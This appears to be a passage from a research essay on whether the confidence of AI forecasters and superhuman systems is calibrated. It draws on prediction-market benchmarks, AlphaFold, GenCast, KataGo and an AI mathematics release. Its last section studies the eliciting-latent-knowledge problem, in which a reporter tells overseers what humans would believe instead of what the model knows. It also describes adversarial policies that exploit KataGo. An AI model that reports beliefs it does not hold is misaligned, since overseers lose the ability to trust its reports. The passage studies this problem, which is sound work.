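Human crowds, at least, seem fairly well calibrated over short and medium ranges. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

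One of the more detailed measurements for AI dates from December 2025, before the bots caught up. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench and tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which resolved in October and November 2025. The models received each question with its rules but no news. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error, 0.120, and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the highest, 0.395.

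The second figure is probably too high. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50% on all but one question. If these numbers were the chance of "yes", it would have predicted "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time. It was right 65% of the time, so the numbers were probably its confidence in whichever answer it chose. If so, its average confidence was 80% and it was overconfident by about 15 points. This result doesn't support Nel's conclusion, based on the higher figure, that extended reasoning harms calibration.

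Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction. Its errors at the extremes matter for long-range forecasts, which often involve small probabilities. It gave 36 events a chance below 10%, averaging about 5%. If it had been calibrated, about two of them would have happened, but seven did. It gave 20 events a chance above 90%, and only 14 of them happened.

Results were more favourable on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that also draws on prediction markets. Its developers reported in 2025 that many models had small calibration errors. Neither result is a good estimate of how well calibrated today's leading bots are, because newer models have overtaken the ones tested, and the bots also have news searches and other aids that the KalshiBench models lacked.

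### From months to decades

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander asked two commercial AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040 (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten). FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave 7%, and Preseen's gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question.

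The agreement is only partly reassuring, because all three could be making the same mistake. Much of FutureSearch's reasoning can be checked. It noted that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that fifty years of work on vaccines had failed. It also warned that the US has no routine national count of colds, so even in 2040 nobody may be able to say whether the rate has halved.

Waiting until 2040 would be of limited help, because by then the makers of the system being scored would probably have retired it long before. Bots have matched the Pros only since spring 2026, so no forecast they have made at that level can have been tested over even a year. Any trust in the 7% has to come from the bots' short-range record or from what people know about long-range forecasting in general.

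Forecasts lose skill at longer horizons, but they can stay calibrated. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) examined expert forecasts of US inflation. The forecasts resolved almost 70% of the uncertainty about the current quarter and almost none about any later quarter. The larger errors didn't come from systematic mistakes, and the forecasts for later quarters were about as good as always predicting the long-run average. A forecaster who has no specific knowledge can stay calibrated by using a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past.

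A forecaster can get a base rate for inflation by averaging over its long history. For a project to end the common cold, the forecaster has to choose a comparison, such as past attempts to develop a cold vaccine or all ambitious medical projects, and each gives a different base rate. Short-range questions give little practice in making this choice if recent news is enough to answer most of them.

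Some AI systems become more overconfident the further ahead they forecast. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested models that predict numerical series, such as electricity demand. To forecast far ahead, these models can predict a short stretch, treat that prediction as data, and then predict the next stretch. All the tested models that worked this way were overconfident over long ranges, though less so when they predicted longer stretches at a time. Language models forecast distant events differently, but they may also build on earlier guesses without accounting for how uncertain those guesses were.

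Direct evidence about human forecasts over decades is scarce. Luke Muehlhauser's review *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) found that most old forecasts can't support firm conclusions because they were too vague or lacked probabilities. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes checks on such forecasts as almost non-existent. It cites a 2013 study in which 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. These success rates alone don't show poor calibration, since a forecaster who gave each longer-range forecast a 14% chance of success would have been calibrated.

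The most encouraging study, Philip Tetlock and colleagues' *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So long-range skill exists in some fields, but the study deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely.

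Even when the outcome of a ten-year forecast is known, it can be unclear whether the forecast was accurate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a project in which experts gave probabilities that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 expected attacks, and apparently one happened. This doesn't establish that the experts were too pessimistic, because if 2.75 had been exactly right and the attacks were independent, there would still have been about a one in four chance of seeing one attack or none. At the top of the experts' range, 5.4 attacks, that chance would have been only about 3%.

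*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) suggests measuring how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon and using the trend to estimate how accurate longer-range forecasts will be. Researchers could do this for AI forecasters with horizons of one month, six months and, eventually, a few years. A smooth decline in accuracy would be useful evidence, but researchers would still have to assume that nothing new goes wrong between the longest horizon in the data and the one that matters.

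### How many resolved questions would it take?

Small probabilities are hard to check even when many questions resolve. Alexander also asked the two systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's 2.2%. The gap is only 1.2 percentage points, but anyone deciding whether to fund a campaign for the treaty would expect more than twice the benefit at the higher figure.

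Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to many events and the true rate is 2%. An evaluator wants a test with at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true rate of 1%, and an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 2%. The standard approximation for the number of independent resolved questions is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} + 0.842\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98}}{0.02 - 0.01}\right)^2 \approx 790.$$

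The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. With about 800 questions, the evaluator expects eight events if the forecaster is right and sixteen if the true rate is twice as high. An exact calculation gives a slightly larger number of questions, because events come in whole numbers.

The same formula gives these requirements for other pairs of rates:

| Stated probability | True rate | Independent questions needed |
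|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 70 |
| 7% | 14% | about 100 |
| 7% | 8.8% | about 1,300 |
| 1% | 2.2% | about 570 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 |

A large tournament could reach the numbers in the first two rows, but the others are much harder to reach. Suppose a tournament scores 300 questions three times a year, and a bot gives a 1% probability on one in twenty of them. The bot would make 45 such forecasts a year, so it would need almost 18 years to make 800.

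Correlated outcomes raise the number further. If questions come in groups of $m$ and outcomes within each group have correlation $\rho$, the evaluator has to multiply the number of questions by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the evaluator needs about 2,300 questions instead of 800. If all 20 outcomes in a group always coincide, each group counts as one question and the evaluator needs about 16,000.

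Forecasts for 2040 could be strongly correlated. FutureSearch's system described halving the rate of colds as "an extraordinarily high bar" unless transformative AI speeds up the work. Forecasts about cancer deaths, energy prices or unemployment in 2040 may also depend on whether transformative AI arrives. If so, a thousand such forecasts could prove accurate or inaccurate together, mostly because of one judgement about AI.

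### Questions unlike any that have resolved

Forecasters' record on AI progress is worse than their record on most other subjects. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters and subject experts forecast how well AI would do on three tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*. The superforecasters' weakness on AI does not show in the overall results, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

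The three AI questions are closely related, so they count as fewer than three independent failures. But forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who had underestimated it most. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, followed in November.

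People with a good record of forecasting AI's technical progress may have a poor record on other subjects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checked each claim in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions about AI. The technical predictions held up, but most of those about politics and culture did not.

A change in a question's form can also make AI forecasts worse, even over short horizons. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that experts expect this to improve gradually. Many policy questions are conditional, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government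 didn't choose.

Researchers at the institute are working around this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. They can replay a game many times from the same saved position to see how often each outcome occurs, then change one decision and replay it again. This gives them known answers to conditional and causal questions, which are rarely available in the real world. A century of game time also passes quickly. Before anyone relied on good calibration in Freeciv for real history, they would still need an argument that it carries over.

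Experiments also provide questions whose answers nobody knows in advance, and they can resolve quickly. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. Half of the changes were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five leading models predicted the new score before the researchers trained each program. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction of the change right 82% of the time. Its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49 with the actual changes, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

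Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimated large changes. When the actual change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. But someone using a forecast starts from the prediction and wants to know what outcome to expect. The slope of predictions against outcomes was 0.61, and multiplying it by the slope of outcomes against predictions must give $R^2$. The second slope is therefore

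$$0.49 / 0.61 \approx 0.80.$$

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change one standard deviation larger, the actual change was only about 0.8 standard deviations larger on average, so its predictions were slightly too extreme. The corresponding figures were about 0.68 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.62 for Kimi K3.

Performance also varied widely between tasks that look similar. Opus 5.5's $R^2$ was 0.94 for programs that classify toxic comments and 0.39 for programs that identify dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81 across tasks. If a model's record on one machine-learning task predicts its performance on another so poorly, its record on elections and company earnings is weak evidence of how well it can forecast the outcome of an unprecedented treaty.

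Alexander rejected the 1% and 2.2% forecasts for the treaty because he thought the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters had proved themselves. He admitted that it was awkward to dismiss them the first time they seriously challenged his views. His objection is reasonable, but it doesn't justify any particular higher number. A short-range record is good evidence that a system can find relevant facts, use base rates and avoid common mistakes, so its forecast is a sensible starting point, but the record isn't evidence that the system can distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance of something with no close precedent. A funder who would support the campaign at 5% but not at 1% should therefore examine the reasons behind the forecast, such as whether the verification technology could work and what each government would gain.

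## What happened when the confidence of superhuman systems was later checked?

AI forecasters have only recently matched people, but some specialised AI systems have been far better than people for years. No biologist can work out a protein's shape from its sequence alone, and Go professionals often can't judge whether a top program is right about a complicated position. People couldn't check these systems' confidence at first, but many of the answers are now known from experiments, weather observations and game results.

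### Protein structure

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, called residues. Its predictions for 200 million proteins are public, but laboratories have measured the structures of only a tiny share of them.

Each prediction comes with a score from 0 to 100 for every residue, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurate the prediction is around that residue. It also comes with a predicted aligned error for every pair of residues, which estimates how far out of place one residue would be if a researcher lined up the prediction and the real structure at the other. Users need this second estimate to judge whether distant parts of a protein are positioned correctly relative to each other.

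AlphaFold learned both kinds of confidence from experiments. DeepMind trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, so the true error of each prediction was available. The true score for a residue depends on its distances to its neighbours. Let $f_t$ be the share of those distances that the prediction gets right to within $t$ ångströms (an ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is

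$$100 \times \frac{f_{0.5} + f_1 + f_2 + f_4}{4}.$$

Part of the network learned to predict this score for AlphaFold's own output, and pLDDT is that prediction. A pLDDT of 90 means an expected score of 90 out of 100, not a 90% chance of being right. The predicted aligned error works similarly, except that the network predicts the measured displacement of each pair of residues.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray data for proteins from the six months ending in May 2022, after DeepMind had trained the system. They aligned each prediction with the laboratory structure and measured how far each residue was from its position in that structure. Because proteins are flexible, the researchers also compared pairs of laboratory structures of the same protein in different crystals.

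| | Median error | More than 2 Å out of place |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

AlphaFold's errors grew steadily as its confidence fell. In DeepMind's own tests, its confidence score, pLDDT, was too high about as often as it was too low, and its correlation with the true score was 0.76. The predictions were also accurate enough to be useful. *AlphaFold two years on* describes 215 protein structures for which a standard shortcut had probably failed. The shortcut needs a good starting model of the protein, and it worked for 208 of the structures when it started from AlphaFold's predictions.

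However, a high pLDDT didn't rule out a large error, meaning one over 2 Å. About 86% of the residues in the study scored above 90. Multiplying each band's share of residues by its error rate shows that this top band contained roughly two-thirds of the large errors. Ignoring every residue below 90 would have reduced the rate of large errors only from about 13% to 10%.

Some of these errors aren't evidence against pLDDT, which measures only local accuracy. A section of a protein can have the right internal shape but sit at the wrong angle to the rest, leaving its residues far from their correct positions. Terwilliger and colleagues found that distances between residues about 50 Å apart were typically off by 0.7 Å, compared with 0.1 Å for close neighbours. A separate score, predicted aligned error, is meant to estimate this kind of error.

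But local details were sometimes wrong too. Where pLDDT was at least 70, 7% of side chains, the parts that stick out from a protein's backbone, clearly contradicted the X-ray data, compared with 2% for pairs of laboratory structures. Residues that scientists had discussed in their papers, often because of their role in the protein's function, were wrong as often as other residues. AlphaFold also did not account for drugs or other small molecules bound to the protein, which can change its shape.

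The test covered proteins that laboratories had crystallised, and AlphaFold learned mainly from the structures of such proteins. In the study, 86% of residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with only 36% of residues in human proteins. Many of the low scores in human proteins are probably appropriate, because they fall in regions with no fixed shape. But a high score is harder to interpret for a protein that nobody can crystallise, because whatever prevents crystallisation might also change AlphaFold's errors.

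### Weather

Weather agencies express uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same place and time. If all the forecasts give nearly the same temperature, the ensemble is confident. Google DeepMind's GenCast learned from decades of past weather to turn random noise into plausible future weather, and it produces an ensemble by repeating this with different noise. Forecasters can check the ensemble against the actual weather within days.

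Forecasters check an ensemble's confidence by dividing its spread (the standard deviation of its forecasts) by the typical error of its average forecast. A ratio of 1 means the ensemble is about as uncertain as it should be, and a ratio below 1 means it is overconfident. *GenCast* (2023) reports ratios usually close to 1, and calibration at least as good as that of ENS, the leading conventional ensemble. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which introduced a rival model, found that GenCast's spread was mostly too wide, so GenCast was, if anything, underconfident.

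Plenty of past weather data doesn't guarantee this result. DeepMind also made an ensemble by varying the starting conditions of GraphCast, an earlier model that had learned to make a single best forecast, and this ensemble was consistently overconfident. *HRRRCast* (2025) reports an average ratio of only 0.6 on selected variables for a regional model that forecasts storms in fine detail. If that model's errors follow a normal distribution, a range that should contain the actual weather 90% of the time would contain it only about 68% of the time.

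What a model learns to optimise makes a difference. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compared HRRRCast with a model trained on the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for which lower is better. If $X$ and $X'$ are two random forecasts from the ensemble and $y$ is what happened, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

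The first term penalises forecasts that are far from the outcome, and the second rewards spread, so an ensemble that is too narrow loses more than it gains. The model trained this way was much closer to calibrated, while HRRRCast was still overconfident in many variables. HRRRCast's developers still saw good reasons to keep their approach, because it produces sharper and more realistic storms.

A ratio near 1 is also an average, which can hide failures in rare weather. Suppose an ensemble's spread is exactly right in 99% of cases, but in the other 1% its errors are three times as large as its spread implies. The overall ratio is

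$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 9}} \approx 0.96.$$

This looks excellent, although the ratio in the rare cases is 0.33. A city deciding whether to prepare for a record heatwave would need the ratio for record-breaking events alone. The training data also contain the fewest examples of these events, or none as extreme.

### Go

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, estimates each side's chance of winning. It played a very large number of games against itself, and part of its network learned to predict who won them. During a game, it also searches possible continuations and combines its estimates for the positions it reaches. These estimates can be checked against the result of the game.

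In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the numbers inside it. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surround and capture the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play at a level much stronger than the best humans. Amateurs could beat the attacker, so it wasn't simply better at Go.

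In games it lost to the attacker, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo could remain confident many moves after its position had become hopeless. If a game is lost, a 99% forecast of a win has a Brier score of 0.98, while a 50% forecast has a score of 0.25. The attacker's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly. The attacker was a far weaker player in general, but it had trained on games of exactly this kind.

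Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Once it was known, a Go expert on the team learned the trick without computer help and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People have also used the trick to beat several other superhuman programs. Those programs could therefore have made the same mistake if a user had asked them for a second opinion on such a position.

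KataGo's developer began adding similar positions to its training in December 2022. The updated program learned to beat the original attacker but lost to retrained attackers. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested further defences, including nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The table shows how many search steps KataGo used per move; 64 steps are already enough for superhuman play.

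| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on known attacks | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, a different kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
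| After nine rounds, a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

More search did help. *Beyond the Board* reports that the 65% in the fourth row fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 search steps. But every defence failed against some new attacker, and so did a program built on a different type of neural network. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring trick, which people would have found no harder to stop than the original. The attack in the fifth row worked differently, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

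These win rates don't measure how confident the defended versions were while losing. A program that loses 42% of its games is perfectly calibrated if it had put its chance of winning at 58%. The defences could therefore have improved KataGo's calibration either more or less than the table suggests.

A program can also misjudge unusual positions when nobody is attacking it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) tested a different network on a textbook problem in which Black can save its stones by a rare kind of sacrifice. The network rated one position in the solution at 0.99 for White, almost the maximum. The study suggests that the training data contained too few such patterns. Textbook authors look for deceptive positions, so this problem isn't typical of Go either.

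### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Each manuscript is in effect a prediction that its proof is valid. Checks by mathematicians and by the proof-checking software Lean serve as the ground truth.

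OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, describes Lean versions of many of the proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing cost and statistics about the problems attempted. It doesn't mention a probability that any given result is correct.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. The mistake invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Retraction Watch quotes the mathematician Alex Townsend, who wasn't surprised that one error had affected three papers and suspected there would be more.

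Three of the 722 manuscripts, about 0.4%, were withdrawn within a day, which is too short a time to find every error. Even a final count would measure only accuracy. If the model had given every manuscript a 99% chance of being correct, about seven should eventually fail, and at 95% about 36 should. Without such probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score or check whether the model was less confident in the withdrawn papers than in the rest. The release therefore can't show that the model's confidence is a reliable guide to which proofs are right, however many turn out to be correct.

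The published papers also cover only a selection of the model's attempts. To judge its confidence, an evaluator would need to know how many of its other attempts, on more than 3,600 problems, ended in a proof that it presented as correct. This can matter a lot. In First Proof, an earlier test with ten research problems, models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, The Sociable reported. Newer models are much better at mathematics, but a confident-sounding proof still doesn't give the probability that it is correct.

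A proof that passes Lean's check is correct whatever probability the model would have given it, so there is no need to rely on the model's confidence. Lean could also test the model's calibration. Before adding the further Lean proofs it plans, OpenAI could have the model estimate the probability that each unchecked argument is valid, then compare those estimates with what the checking finds.

### What the good results had in common

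| System | Source of its confidence | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Training on measured errors in its own predictions | Reliable on average, with some large errors at high confidence |
| GenCast | Training on decades of actual weather | Spread close to actual error on average |
| KataGo | Training on results of games against itself | Often over 99% sure of winning games it lost to attackers |
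| OpenAI's mathematics model | No published confidence | Accuracy can be checked, but calibration can't |

AlphaFold and GenCast gave reliable uncertainty estimates on cases similar to the many checked answers they had learned from. Both had also learned to estimate uncertainty, AlphaFold by predicting its own errors and GenCast by generating a range of outcomes. Learning from many correct answers isn't enough to make uncertainty estimates reliable, since GraphCast and HRRRCast also did so and the ensembles made from them were overconfident.

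KataGo's training also included a large supply of checked answers, but they showed only who wins when KataGo plays itself. If neither side can find the moves to capture a ring of stones, the ring is usually safe, and a high estimated chance of winning is correct for those games. That estimate became badly wrong against a different opponent, although the rules of Go had not changed. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause of the weakness.

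People also couldn't tell which positions were unfamiliar to KataGo. A larger ring or a different arrangement of stones inside it makes little difference to a human player, but such changes were enough to defeat a program that had trained on the earlier version. A question that looks ordinary to the person asking may be unlike any question on which the model's confidence is reliable, and the confidence figure may not show this.

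A general language model has no direct equivalent of pLDDT for a new kind of question, because nobody has graded answers to train it on. Its confidence has to carry over from other subjects. The specialised systems provide no test of this because each works in a single domain. The more direct evidence is discouraging. Models trained to predict their own accuracy did so less well in unfamiliar domains, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was badly overconfident about open conjectures.

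KataGo's failures could make the outlook seem worse than it is. Finding them took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and someone who asks a language model about the economy in 2060 isn't searching for its worst mistake. But a user can select for a model's mistakes by accident. If a model rates 10,000 possible drugs and the user develops the one with the highest rating, the model has probably overrated that drug.

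A program trained to beat KataGo found a weakness that three years of ordinary games had not revealed. Before relying on a language model's confidence about an unverifiable question, evaluators could run a similar search, looking through the most closely related questions with known answers for ones the model gets wrong with confidence. If they soon find many, they have reason to distrust its confidence, even if its average calibration score is good. A long search that finds few is better evidence that the confidence can be trusted than a good score on randomly chosen questions. The search could still miss errors, since defended versions of KataGo beat every attacker they had trained against before losing to a new one.

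## Does reported confidence reflect what the model knows or what people would believe?

A model can have the information to answer a question correctly and still report misleading confidence. Human judgements play a large part in training language models, so a model might learn to report what people would believe. This would be hard to notice on questions people can check, because people usually end up believing the right answer. On questions they can't check, the model's confidence could be as mistaken as theirs, even if it had worked out the truth.

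A model "knows" something here if its computations contain the information and use it to make accurate predictions. The problem doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs the way people do.

### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a video of the room and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so the owners approve any plan whose predicted video looks good. But a video can also look good if a thief has left a fake diamond or tampered with the camera. To predict that video accurately, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

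The owners therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

Training could produce a direct translator, which puts the predictor's information into human terms, so it reports that the diamond is gone if the predictor's computation implies that. Training could also produce a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. In the simple cases people reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. They disagree only when a trick is good enough to fool people, which is when the owners most need an honest answer. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it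 copies their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the training data. For example, a trusted person could secretly stage a theft and label the video, knowing what happened even if viewers don't. This rules out a reporter that simulates the viewers, but a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who would have spotted the trick, still gets a perfect score. AI assistants could teach people enough science to stage and label harder cases. But the predictor might have learned things that people couldn't discover with a similar amount of computing power, even with that help. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people available would then pass every test and still miss some thefts.

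Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it probably would. They also give a reason for optimism, which is that the predictor already represents what is going on, so translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer. But a language model learns from human writing, so it needs a good model of human beliefs anyway.

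In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised part of this argument as theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that gets the best possible score in all circumstances simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. This second result assumes that the training method does not favour any system over others that score equally well, so it could fail to hold for a method that favours direct translators for some other reason, such as their internal structure.

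It is difficult to train a reporter to report what the predictor knows rather than what people would believe. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state, as a direct translator's would be. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that defeats this proposal. It uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers vary with that state, but they are still based on what people would believe.

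### What a human simulator's confidence would look like

The same argument applies to confidence. Let $q$ be the probability that a claim is true, given everything the model knows. A direct translator reports $q$. A human simulator reports the probability that a human judge would accept the claim. If the judge accepts a true claim with probability $s$ and a false one with probability $f$, that probability is

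$$qs + (1-q)f.$$

When the judge can check the answer reliably, $s = 1$ and $f = 0$, so the formula gives $q$ and the two reporters agree. Here is what each would report about a claim with a 30% chance of being true:

| Judge | Accepts true claims | Accepts false claims | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can check the answer | 100% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Makes some mistakes | 90% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
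| Can't tell true from false | 70% | 70% | 30% | 70% |

A human simulator can therefore be perfectly calibrated on all checkable questions and match the direct translator's discrimination and Brier score on them. It needs the same knowledge as the translator, because predicting the result of a check requires evidence about the answer. In the last row, however, its 70% carries no information about whether the claim is true.

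Ordinary calibration tests can detect a cruder kind of human simulator, a model that reports how confident people would be before checking an answer. If people are 85% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time, a model that copies their confidence is overconfident by 15 points on questions with known answers.

Sometimes an evaluator asks a human judge to settle an unverifiable question and scores the model against the verdict. The model is then in effect forecasting the judge. A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty, but about the verdict. With the judge who can't tell true from false, a model that reports 70% expects a Brier penalty of 0.21. One that reports its real 30% expects

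$$0.21 + (0.70 - 0.30)^2 = 0.37.$$

An evaluator who used these verdicts as ground truth would conclude that the human simulator was well calibrated and the direct translator was badly underconfident. Testing more questions would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

### Does a model's confidence come from its own knowledge?

If stated confidence reflects what a particular model knows, it should predict that model's performance better than it predicts another model's. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* with 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to answer yes or no to whether it could solve each problem in six sets covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

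On the factual questions, the models seemed to share an estimate of difficulty but have different thresholds for saying yes. When two models disagreed, the generally more confident one was almost always the one that said yes. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions used here without their source passages, a single shared factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. The pattern was less clear in mathematics and programming.

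Moran and Whiting then compared models in pairs. If one model predicts that it can solve a problem and another predicts that it can't, the first should be more likely to succeed. This relationship averaged 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It vanished when Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy. Claude's confidence predicted Gemini's performance about as well as it predicted Claude's.

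The MATH problem set seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072, but reasoning models often solved the problems when asked only whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they wanted to know whether a model can judge its abilities without using them. A user may not care how a model arrives at useful confidence, but working through a problem helps only if the attempt is a good guide to the truth, and nobody can confirm that on an unverifiable question.

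For each problem set, they also asked one typical model the same confidence question 20 times and compared its average confidence with the average across all the models. The group average was usually better at predicting which answers the typical model would get right. For GPT-4o on MATH, the group average had an AUROC of 0.742, compared with 0.630 for GPT-4o's own average. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the figures were 0.750 and 0.622.

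The models' final judgements did not reflect some useful information. On legal questions, a simple classifier that counted features of the question and of Gemini Flash's reasoning, including words such as "maybe" and "wait", had an AUROC of 0.788. The model's own yes-or-no judgements scored 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Features of the question alone reached 0.662, so only part of the classifier's advantage came from the reasoning. The classifier needed answers that someone had already marked right or wrong.

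These results show that the models' confidence reflected little knowledge specific to each model, but not that it came from human beliefs. The models may share an estimate of which questions are hard for language models, and direct translators with similar strengths would share it too. The models' performance also followed a largely shared pattern, though on questions that divided the models, this pattern only weakly matched the one in their confidence. The study covers only yes-or-no judgements, and confidence given as a percentage might reveal more.

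How consistently a model answers reworded versions of a problem can indicate the problem's difficulty, even when its original answer is correct. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured a problem's difficulty by the share of other models that got it wrong. They then reworded each problem in seven ways and recorded how often a model changed its answer. On two sets of competition mathematics, the correlations between changing answers and difficulty were 0.53 and 0.56. Among problems the model had originally got right, they were still 0.42 and 0.55. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly solved a problem about complex numbers that three-quarters of the other models had failed. Across the seven rewordings, it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice.

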